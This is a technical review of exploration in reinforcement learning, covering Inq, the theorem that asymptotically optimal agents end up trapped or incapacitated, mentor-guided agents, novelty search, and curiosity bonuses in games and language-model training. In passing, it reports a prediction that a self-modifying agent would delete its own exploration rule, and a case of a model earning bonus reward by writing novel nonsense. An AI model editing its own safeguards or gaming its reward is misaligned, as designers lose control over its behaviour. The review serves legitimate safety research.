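Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe the first agent that meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including random ones. They call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, where an expedition of m steps is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

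min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. When it follows no expedition, it maximises expected reward.

Inq has to choose an expedition again at every step to finish it. It has some chance of doing so because it also considers expeditions it could have begun a few steps earlier. For a three-step expedition, the probability of each choice is at most 1/36, so the chance of completing it can be as low as one in 46,656. If Inq were locked into long expeditions, its value would keep falling sharply however long it had been learning, so choosing again at each step is useful even though it seems inefficient.

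Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard does not apply to Inq, because Inq makes some of its choices at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion. It never stops exploring, but at any late step it almost certainly takes the action it thinks best. This schedule can fail if an opportunity appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to only 2, so the agent may miss every opportunity after the first. Inq avoids this problem by exploring more when it has more to learn.

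Inq's prior limits how much it can learn in total, and the proof that Inq succeeds starts from this limit. If the expected information gain from some expedition stayed substantial, Inq would keep completing that expedition and would exceed the limit. The expected gain from every expedition must therefore shrink to zero. Since Inq always assigns some probability to the true environment, this can happen only if its predictions about every course of action become accurate, which lets it choose the best one. The proof assumes that Inq doesn't look further and further ahead over time, which is true of any agent with a constant discount factor.

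### Why such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated

An agent that is already in an irreversible trap meets these standards automatically. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. He concludes, in words suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues proved a general theorem along these lines a year after they introduced Inq. They assume that the true environment has "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1, the maximum. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it within some fixed number of steps and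 with at least some fixed probability.

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step from a familiar machine and never again pulls a nearby red lever that paid nothing in 100 pulls. A second world is identical except that the 101st pull would bring a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and earns 0.6 per step in each. In the second world it could get 1 at any time by pulling the lever, so its value stays 0.4 below the best available. A computer program could simulate this second world, so the strong standard requires the agent to do well there. The agent must therefore pull the lever a 101st time and, by the same argument, a 102nd time, and so on without end.

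Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and they extend it from single actions to plans of any fixed length by adding one action at a time. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often. The "No Heaven" assumption matters because an agent that already earned close to 1 per step would have nothing to gain from exploring in case a different world offered more reward.

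Now suppose each pull of the lever also has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent. The chance that it survives n pulls is 0.999^n, which is 37% after a thousand pulls and 0.7% after five thousand, and approaches zero as the pulls continue. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting chances to pull the lever, for example because someone takes the lever away.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every event, so they do not need an exact definition of destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They compare this to a mental hospital where a patient could use even a pen for self-harm, so removing everything that could be used that way leaves the patient able to do very little.

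The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is slightly weaker. For these agents, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, which means the agent no longer spends a lasting share of its time in situations where it could cause the event.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. An agent that pulled the red lever with probability 1/t at step t would pull it about 21 times in the first billion steps, so its chance of being destroyed by then would be only 2%. The theorem also doesn't show that incapacity is always bad, since an agent that has lost access to the red lever but still earns 0.6 per step has lost nothing it needed. Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" would be the wrong word for a chess program that can't destroy itself, and reserve it for advanced agents in the real world.

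Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not the "No Heaven" assumption holds, so they would be little safer if it were false.

The theorem's most important limit is that it does not cover agents that aim for less than asymptotic optimality. The red lever is a problem because an asymptotically optimal agent must succeed even in a world where the 101st pull works differently from the first hundred. An agent that gives such worlds very little probability can leave the lever alone and still maximise expected utility. One of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He did not test the idea, although he realised that he might be missing something wonderful. This seems the right decision, which suggests that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent that can die.

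Matching some benchmark is the only stronger guarantee Cohen and colleagues know of that avoids this result in general environments. In an online discussion of the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter suggests comparing an agent with the best strategy from a restricted class, such as strategies that a short program can describe. That class would exclude the strategy of just picking the best answer, which no agent could know in advance.

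### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which uses a benchmark of this kind. Mentee maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor could be a person, or an existing program that people trust to be safe. Mentee starts with a prior over possible environments and another over how the mentor might behave. The more it expects to learn about either by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

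They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the value of following the mentor. The proof resembles the one for Inq. Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its predictions of the value of following the mentor become accurate. If its own plan had a lower value, it would change the plan. Mentee's planning horizon must stay bounded, as Inq's must, and the mentor's policy must be among those Mentee considers possible.

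If the mentor never touches the red lever, Mentee doesn't need to either, so it may never find out that the 101st pull would have brought a reward of 1 forever. Mentee can do better than its mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

Mentee could also let the mentor veto dangerous actions, which would interrupt it less. Cohen and colleagues prefer this method when the mentor can recognise every danger. But a mentor may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if the agent starts it.

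Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and the other learning agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

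This is a fair demonstration of the theorem, but it was an easy test for Mentee. The mentor knew about every trap, and it was easy to beat because it wandered at random. The guarantee also doesn't make Mentee safe in general. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but it can still walk into a trap while maximising reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring to bringing up children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

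An earlier design by V. Kosoy gives a stronger guarantee in simpler worlds. In a world with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite. This method fails in a world where the agent never returns to the same state, such as a long conversation.

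### Whether an agent would keep its exploration steps

Some designs include an exploration step, which makes the agent take an action it would almost certainly not take otherwise. According to the online essay *Musings on Exploration*, this step is meant to correct false beliefs about untried actions. Beliefs about very unlikely actions are also unreliable, because the error in estimating an action's consequences can grow in inverse proportion to the action's probability. For an action with a probability of 0.001, the error could be a thousand times larger than for an action that is certain.

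The essay nevertheless argues against exploration steps. An agent that explores forever in a world with irreversible traps is bound to meet a catastrophe. The essay's examples of actions not worth exploring include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying an aircraft downwards when it is near the ground. The essay predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own program would remove the exploration step. AIXI already chooses the policy with the highest expected utility given its current beliefs, so by its own calculation an added exploration step can only make things worse.

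The loss can be very large for a patient agent. Suppose an exploration rule adds a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal action at every step, and the agent otherwise receives a reward of 0.6 per step. The rule lowers the value of the agent's future from 60 to about 59.4 with a discount factor of 0.99, and from 6,000 to about 3,000 with a discount factor of 0.9999. An agent that cares about the distant future therefore has a strong reason to remove the rule, but it also has the most to gain from exploring well.

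The essay acknowledges that exploration steps would cure the dogmatic prior, which keeps AIXI from trying anything new by making it expect hell if it does. It instead recommends Kosoy's remedy, in which the agent asks a human to choose whenever it suspects a trap. Later, the agent should be able to recognize most traps from evidence elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests show that firing a whole arsenal would be disastrous. A false belief in a trap would cause lasting trouble only if the agent could test it no other way than by stepping into the supposed trap.

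A commenter replies that some hypotheses could predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then mislead the agent, so earlier evidence could not rule them out. An agent that asks for help at exactly that moment can still avoid the trap. The human's advice is therefore useful throughout the agent's life, not only at the start.

Another commenter doubts that an agent would remove an exploration step that it could see was useful. The commenter compares the step to the "chicken rule", which is for agents that choose by proving theorems about their own actions. Under this rule, the agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. Without the rule, an agent that proved it won't cross a bridge could also prove anything about what would happen if it did, because any conclusion follows from a false assumption. The rule prevents such proofs, and the agent never has to carry it out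 if its axioms are consistent. The agent might keep the rule because it couldn't reason about the alternatives without it.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different agents. A perfect Bayesian planner gains nothing from an exploration step, but an agent that knows its estimates of untried actions are unreliable could reasonably use one, at least for actions it can undo.

### Troll Bridge

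Troll Bridge is a decision problem that people have used to argue against exploration steps. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge. If it crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. In the version for agents that choose by proof, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, because only then would such an agent explore a bad action. Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, credits the results about the problem to Sam Eisenstat.

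Suppose the agent starts by valuing a crossing at 0.4, so it stays put. Exploration occasionally sends it across, and each time the troll blows up the bridge. The agent concludes that crossing is worth nothing. It would get 1 if it crossed because it thought crossing was best, but each explosion gives it less reason to. Exploration usually corrects false beliefs, but here it keeps the agent in a local equilibrium.

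*Musings on Exploration* rejects this argument even though its author opposes exploration steps. A troll that knew what to look for could defeat almost any method of exploring. It could blow up the bridge whenever the agent chose at random, or whenever the agent estimated the value of information above some level. It could punish a person for thinking "I feel like doing something unusual". The author suggests that Thompson sampling might avoid this problem because it has no separate exploration step, but a commenter points out that it still draws its beliefs at random. The author then agrees that a troll could target crossings that the agent didn't rank highest.

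The objection is convincing. An experiment can reveal what an action does only if the result doesn't depend on whether the action is an experiment, and in Troll Bridge the troll makes it depend on that. Troll Bridge shows that exploration can mislead an agent, but it gives no reason to avoid exploration steps in particular. Irreversible traps are a better reason to avoid them, because such traps can exist without a troll.

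### Whether a world contains a trap

One reply to *Musings on Exploration* argues that a trap depends partly on how someone divides up an agent's uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and to hell with probability 0.3, while action B leads to each with probability 0.5. If this is a single environment with random results, A is the better choice, and an agent that takes A and ends up in hell followed the best policy but was unlucky.

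The same situation can also be described as a set of possible worlds, each with a fixed result for every action. If the results are independent, there is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that A leads to hell and B to heaven. In those worlds, the agent that takes A has fallen into a trap, and its regret grows at every later step. Its prior, utility function and choice are the same as before. The only difference is that it is now compared with an agent that knows the result instead of one that knows the odds.

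The commenter concludes that nobody can realistically promise an agent that will deal with every trap, but designers can aim for one that does as well as possible given their own beliefs. This favours a Bayes-optimal agent with a good prior, though the commenter also gives a practical reason to use methods like Thompson sampling. With a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states, a computer can run Thompson sampling in a reasonable time, while finding the Bayes-optimal policy is probably too hard.

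## Simulation experiments that reward novelty

A simulation can show whether a method gets past a particular obstacle, such as a maze with misleading dead ends. Success there doesn't show that agents need the method everywhere, because many problems lack that obstacle and another method might get past it too.

### Mazes with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. Six sensors measured the robot's distance from the walls, and four showed roughly which way the goal lay. Each network drove the robot for a fixed time and then got a score. Networks with high scores reproduced, with random changes that could make them larger. A run could test up to 250,000 networks.

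Only the scoring differed between the groups. In one group, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In another, it scored higher the farther it finished from the places where other robots had finished. A third group received random scores. The novelty score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)),

where x is the robot's finishing point, μ_1 to μ_k are the k nearest finishing points of other robots, and dist is the squared distance. The other robots include the current population and an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour was unusual at the time. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 1 and 2 units away scores 2. If they finished 5, 6 and 7 units away, it scores about 37.

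This score contains no information about the goal. The experimenters simply checked whether each robot had finished within five units of it.

| | Novelty | Nearness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average networks tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

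In the hard maze, nearness to the goal was no more useful than a random score. The maze has dead ends that run towards the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end 10 units from the goal outscores one that has found the real route but is still 40 units away. Selection therefore removes the second robot, whose descendants might have reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by pushing your fingers together, even though pulling them apart seems the obvious way out.

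A dead end earns a low novelty score once many robots have finished there. A robot on the real route then scores higher because few others have reached that part of the maze, and its descendants can go further.

Novelty search needs an environment that limits the possible new behaviors. When the experimenters removed two outer walls from the maze, a robot could always earn a high novelty score by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five runs in a hundred, not significantly more than the two solved by search guided by the goal score.

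The experimenters had designed the hard maze to have misleading dead ends, so it was a good test of whether novelty search escapes them. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley instead used 360 randomly generated mazes and ran each method ten times on each maze. Novelty search still solved significantly more of them. But every method did worse as the route to the goal got longer, and few mazes with a shortest route above 80 steps were reliably solvable by any of the three methods.

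They also describe an experiment with a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs of each method, selection for novelty produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance walked. A robot that falls forwards travels a little way, so a distance score can favour robots that fall well over those making their first clumsy attempts at a step. A novelty score stops rewarding falls once the robots have tried the main ways of falling.

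An experimenter may not need to measure novelty. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) describes Sugar Search, a method in which new behaviour arises as a by-product of the environment and the objective. It gave competitive results on the same mazes. The maze results are therefore evidence against rewarding nearness to the goal, but they don't show that a program needs an explicit reward for novelty.

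### Whether novelty-seekers would beat coherent agents

These experiments are the basis for Ivan Vendrov's suggestion that coherent agents will lose out to incoherent processes that pursue novelty. One reply is that a coherent agent could seek novelty too, and that the losing programs could not plan. This is right about the experiments. Selection kept whichever networks scored best at the time, much as a greedy agent does, and the process could not predict that a worse position now might lead to a better one later.

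The goal score was also a poor measure of what the experimenters wanted, which was a robot that reached the goal. A robot that finished near the goal in a dead end was of no use to them. They got the robot they wanted by rewarding novelty instead, which is a coherent way to pursue a goal. An agent that cares only about solving mazes like the hard one, and has seen the results, should choose novelty search over the goal score, because novelty search works 97.5% of the time and the goal score only 7.5%.

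The person replying to Vendrov argued more generally that any convincing proof that incoherent searches are better would also convince a coherent agent to use them. Vendrov doubted that the agent could stay in charge of such a search for long, and thought "dissolving into" it was more accurate. Vendrov also pointed out that successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, are easy to trap in sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Natural selection has apparently not required much coherence so far.

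Vendrov accepts that the experiments do not cover programs that can plan how to search. To test the suggestion, someone would have to give a planner and a novelty-seeker the same problems and computing power, and see whether the planner did worse. Even then, people might disagree about which program counted as coherent, because, as Vendrov notes, Bayesian theory has enough free parameters that almost any successful algorithm can be described as an approximation to it.

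The reply leaves a similar gap, because a real program that uses computation to work out when novelty is worth seeking can test fewer robots. The person replying suggested using the Bayesian ideal only as a standard and searching in advance for a fast method that scores well by it. Vendrov asked what would follow if a novelty-driven search for search methods did even better. Neither offered an experiment that could settle this.

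Another participant thought the discussion had confused whether competent agents try to learn more and gain resources, which they commonly do, with whether their preferences ever become coherent. This seems right, because an agent's interest in new things is only weak evidence about its coherence. Both a good planner and a process with no stable goal could show that interest.

### Bonuses in video games

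The programs in the mazes evolved over generations, but researchers have also tested novelty rewards on programs that learn from their own experience, often using Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. An early method gave the program a bonus whenever it failed to predict what would happen next. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested this on 14 games and found that programs with the bonus learned much faster than one that explored by occasionally acting at random. In the game Q\*bert, however, the bonus lowered the score. The program's predictions did not adapt quickly enough to a sudden change in the game's appearance, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

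Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test. The player must cross rooms full of traps, collect keys and open doors, and even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bonus that did much better on the game than earlier methods.

Their method uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random settings and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which is usually small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones. The agent maximises the game's points plus this bonus.

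They compared it with two versions of the same learning algorithm, one without a bonus and one with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Most runs lasted nearly two billion frames.

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for failing to predict the next screen | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
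| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

All six games are considered hard to explore, but random network distillation made a large difference in only three of them. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents did worse with the older kind of bonus than with no bonus.

That low score resulted from the "noisy TV" problem, named after an imagined television whose random static would keep earning an agent a bonus for prediction errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, the randomness came from the controls, because the experimenters had made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not tell whether its next step would take it through the door. The agent with the older bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, collecting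 a bonus for its prediction errors.

A coin toss shows how random network distillation avoids this. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction of the next toss is 1/2, and the squared error is 1/4 however many tosses the agent has seen. But the target network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the agent can learn the outputs for heads and tails, and its bonus for watching the coin shrinks towards zero.

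Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no information about points. These agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and four of the five runs with the best settings reached a top score of 6,700. The agents earned points because they needed keys to reach new rooms. They didn't score highly every time, since they had no reason to repeat anything that had become familiar.

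The bonus also led to behaviour that was useless for scoring. Once an agent with both rewards had collected the points it could get reliably, it often started playing with dangerous objects. For example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. An agent that cared only about points would have no reason to do this once it had learned everything it could use to score.

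The bonus also didn't produce much long-term planning. The first level has six doors and four keys. Each key opens any door but works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. To reach it, the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The bonus for the unseen room was too small and too distant to make the agent save its keys, so it saved them only rarely and by accident. A Bayes-optimal agent would take into account the later gain from saving keys.

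The agent could also take risks freely, because Burda and colleagues let it count the novelty it expected to find after a "game over". By dying, it lost only the time it needed to get back. That is reasonable in a game that always restarts, but it would be a poor way to train an agent for a world with irreversible traps.

A later comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), found much less benefit from bonuses. It tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, so that only the bonus varied. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve performance on Montezuma's Revenge or on a standard set of seven hard games. On easier games, bonuses could lower the score, sometimes below that of an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random.

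This is consistent with the gain from 2,497 to 8,152 in the earlier experiment, which used a different learning algorithm. But it means that the gain depended on the particular combination of bonus, algorithm and training, and may not carry over if one of these changes.

Later papers on exploration in games, listed in Gwern's *‘RL exploration’ directory*, include *Never Give Up* and *Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark*, both from 2020. Another, *Go-Explore*, finds high-scoring routes first and then trains a program to imitate them. So far, bonuses can get a program past some obstacles that stop ordinary training, but a bonus that works in one game may do nothing or cause harm in another.

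### Curiosity and reward as separate goals

The agent with random network distillation kept separate estimates of future points and future novelty, but acted on their sum. *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022) proposes keeping the two separate when choosing actions as well. Its agent has one policy that seeks only reward and another that seeks only information, and at each step it follows whichever has the higher value.

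They measure the value of an observation by how much it changes the agent's memory, whatever the agent uses the memory for. They also add a threshold, η, which they call boredom. The agent ignores information worth less than η, so it doesn't spend its life studying static or trivial details. In the simplest version of the rule, the agent seeks reward if

R ≥ E − η,

where R is the last reward and E is the value of the last piece of information. Otherwise it explores.

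Peterson and Verstynen prove that choosing the more valuable policy is optimal, but only for an agent that wants to maximise the larger of the two values at each step. They derive that goal by assuming that reward and information are equally important for survival. They also assume that curiosity can solve every exploration problem in which learning is possible. Both assumptions may be reasonable for animals, but an agent with a fixed utility function has no reason to accept the first.

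In the example of the two slot machines, the first pull of the unknown machine gives the agent 0.28 bits of information under the flat prior, whether or not it pays. If η is 0.05 and the machine pays 1, the reward is above 0.23 (0.28 − 0.05), so the agent seeks reward next. If the same payoff is measured in units ten times as large, it counts as 0.1, which is below 0.23, so the agent explores. The agent's decision should not depend on the units of utility, but it does because the rule compares utility directly with bits.

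The rule still did well when Peterson and Verstynen compared eight simulated agents that differed only in how they explored. Their agent matched or slightly beat the others on ordinary bandit problems, although its exploration ignored reward. It had a clear advantage on a deceptive problem where rewards fell for the first 20 steps before the better outcome appeared. The other strategies did little better than chance on that problem, for much the same reason that the goal score failed in the hard maze.

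The separate-goals agent also coped better with badly chosen settings, earning a much higher total reward than the other agents across all the settings tried. In a foraging task with 20 targets on a grid, it reached the maximum score of 200 sooner than an agent that mixed the two rewards, which also reached 200. These tasks are small and artificial. The results support keeping curiosity apart from reward as a practical method, but not the stronger claim that doing so removes the conflict between exploration and exploitation, because the agent still has to choose one or the other at each step.

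### Bonuses in training language models

Much of the recent work on exploration bonuses concerns language models. To train a model on mathematics, developers have it write several answers to each problem, check the final answers automatically, and adjust the model to make the correct ones more likely. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that exploration in this kind of training comes mainly from randomness in how the model picks each next piece of text. If the only successful approach to a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each answer, a batch of 16 answers will miss it 98% of the time, leaving no correct answer for the model to learn from.

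Researchers have tried many of the older bonuses here, including upper-confidence bonuses, random network distillation and rewards for answers whose meaning differs from the others (*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, 2026). In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for writing answers to which it assigns a low probability, and for reaching points where several estimates of its future reward disagree. They prove that the first bonus penalises overconfident mistakes and encourages variety among correct answers.

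*Count Counts* (2025) warns that in long answers, a bonus at almost every step encourages aimless exploration. It also corrects the error O'Donoghue and colleagues found in adding up uncertainties along a route.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a more basic fault in some earlier bonuses. They studied training from preferences, in which a reward model learns which of two answers people prefer. The language model is then trained to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the version it started from. The earlier bonuses were meant to make untried answers look attractive by raising the reward model's estimates.

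Li and colleagues proved that the formula behind these bonuses doesn't encourage a language model to try unfamiliar answers. The formula raises the highest total reward the model could achieve after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The easiest way to do that is to raise the reward for answers the reference model already gives often. With the most common penalty, the effects cancel completely, so training produces the same language models with or without the bonus. With several other penalties, the bonus favours familiar answers. The earlier methods had sometimes worked because programmers used approximations that departed from the formula.

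Their own bonus is larger for answers the language model is less likely to give. In one version it is 1/π, where π is the model's probability for the answer, so an answer with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 2 and one with probability 0.01 gets a bonus of 100. They apply the bonus only to answers that lost a comparison, which moves probability from those answers to others.

The experiments compared three versions of a new exploration bonus on two language models, with a third model judging the answers in place of people. With the most common penalty, one of the trained models beat its starting version 78.42% of the time without a bonus and between 79.71% and 81.00% of the time with the new bonuses. The other model's win rate rose from 73.11% to between 74.34% and 74.98%. The earlier formula, without the helpful approximations, gave the same results as no bonus on both models. The gains from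 the new bonuses are small, and the variety of wording in the answers hardly changed.

The gains were larger on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that the model could already solve within two attempts. After training on the rest, they measured how often at least one of 16 answers to a test problem was correct. The average over three sets of test problems was 56.94% without a bonus and between 61.87% and 62.75% with one. This is good evidence that the bonus helps when correct answers are rare, since they had selected training problems with that difficulty.

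Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, got a different result when they added a bonus to ordinary training on mathematics. They applied random network distillation to the language model's internal activity rather than to game screens, and gave the bonus only to correct answers. When incorrect answers could also earn it, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

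They also tried keeping the exploration in a separate model, the "explorer", which trains with the bonus and writes varied solutions. A filter removes wrong, overlong or repetitive solutions and keeps the shortest one left for each problem, up to 500 in all. A second model, the "student", learns to imitate these solutions and then trains on correctness alone. The process can use several explorers and repeat over several rounds. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five sets of mathematics problems.

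| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42 | 61.06 | 27.95 |
| Ordinary | 45.63 | 62.58 | 29.63 |
| Ordinary, with a novelty bonus | 45.08 | 62.20 | 29.21 |
| Ordinary, four times as long | 47.28 | 63.64 | 30.90 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.93 | 64.69 | 32.16 |
| Separate explorers, full method | 51.81 | 66.50 | 34.76 |

Every model performed slightly worse with the bonus added directly than with ordinary training. The bonus also pushed the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions modestly below those of the untrained versions. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward measures only mathematical performance. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward, so training can't detect or repair damage that exploration does elsewhere.

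The bonus made the answers more varied. On one set of problems, the smallest model went from 8.50 different final answers per problem to 9.39. But a model can express the same idea in new words, or reach new wrong answers, without solving more problems.

The separate student avoids most of this harm because it never receives the bonus. In the terms of the earlier proofs, the bonus changes only the explorer's goal. On one set of problems, the full method scored 52.76%, compared with 50.05% for ordinary training. It scored 49.79% without the filter and 49.84% without the final training, so it needed both to beat ordinary training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from short, correct solutions, whether or not a novelty bonus helped to produce them.

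The two papers report different results from adding a bonus directly, although both drew on the same collection of 17,000 problems. When Punjwani and Goldblum measured success as Li and colleagues did, by whether any of 16 answers was correct, the bonus lowered the smallest model's score from 69.16% to 68.61%. This is probably partly because Punjwani and Goldblum kept the easy problems. Their ordinary training method also makes it easier for unlikely pieces of text to become more common, so a bonus had less to add. The models and bonuses differed too, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered most.

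*Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) offers two optional bonuses, one for answers unlike the rest of the batch and one for useful answers, each with a weight of 0.1. An answer one standard deviation more unusual than average therefore gains only 0.1 in reward, which limits the model's incentive to be different for its own sake.

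## Simulation experiments with no reward for exploring

A good planner explores when it expects the information to increase its later reward. A program trained only on reward might therefore learn to explore, as long as exploring leads to higher reward during training. Experimenters have tested this by training programs without an exploration bonus and checking whether they explore.

### Learning to explore from payoffs

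*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposed three conditions under which agents should explore without being rewarded for it. The same task has to recur, so that what the agent learns stays useful. The agent has to remember its earlier attempts, and training has to credit early actions for the later rewards they make possible. Rentschler and Roberts trained agents that met all three conditions, then removed the conditions in turn.

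Each agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, retrained to read a record of recent actions and payoffs and estimate the value of each possible next action. In some tests the agent faced three slot machines. After every pull there was a 1 in n chance that the machines would get new payoff rates, so the agent had n pulls on average to learn about each set of rates. In the other tests it had to cross a small grid with holes in it, and it earned more the sooner it reached a goal. Each grid lasted n attempts on average.

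In the table, 0 is the average score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of an agent that always knows the best action.

| n | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Trained agent, slot machines | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

When the machines changed after every pull, the trained agent did about as well as chance. Its lead over Thompson sampling was largest when a set of machines lasted for three pulls. Thompson sampling doesn't account for how many pulls are left, so it tests machines with uncertain payoffs even when too few pulls remain to use what it learns. The trained agent could learn during training how long a set usually lasts.

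The agent also scored lower when it had less memory. On the slot machines, it scored 0.704 with room for 1,024 tokens (small pieces of text) in its record, 0.547 with 64, and −0.052 with 32. The agent needed more memory on the grid because each attempt took many steps. Its score there fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

These results show that an agent needs recurring tasks and memory to score well, but not that it needs them to explore. An agent that can't remember what it found will score badly however much it explores. It is still reasonable to expect exploration to disappear without recurring tasks or memory, since training on payoffs doesn't reward looking for information the agent can't use.

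### Why exploration survived without credit for later payoffs

Rentschler and Roberts removed the third condition by training agents to ignore all payoffs after the current attempt. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 on the grid, but it hardly fell on the slot machines, where an attempt is a single pull. This is puzzling, because an agent that learns to predict only the next payoff is greedy.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling. A language model's estimates can vary with irrelevant details of the long record it has just read. If they vary more when the agent is less certain, choosing the highest estimate works much like choosing the highest of Thompson sampling's random draws. In repeated trials with the same machines but different records, the agent's choices varied a lot early on and much less later. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge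 having no theory that establishes this mechanism.

A plain greedy agent could produce much the same pattern. Suppose it has a flat prior for each of the three machines. If the first pull fails, that machine's estimate falls below the other two, so the agent tries another one. It leaves the first machine whenever failures outnumber successes. For a machine with payoff rate θ, this eventually happens for certain if θ is at most 1/2, and with probability (1 − θ)/θ otherwise. Averaged over all rates, the chance is

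1/2 + ∫ (1/θ − 1) dθ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

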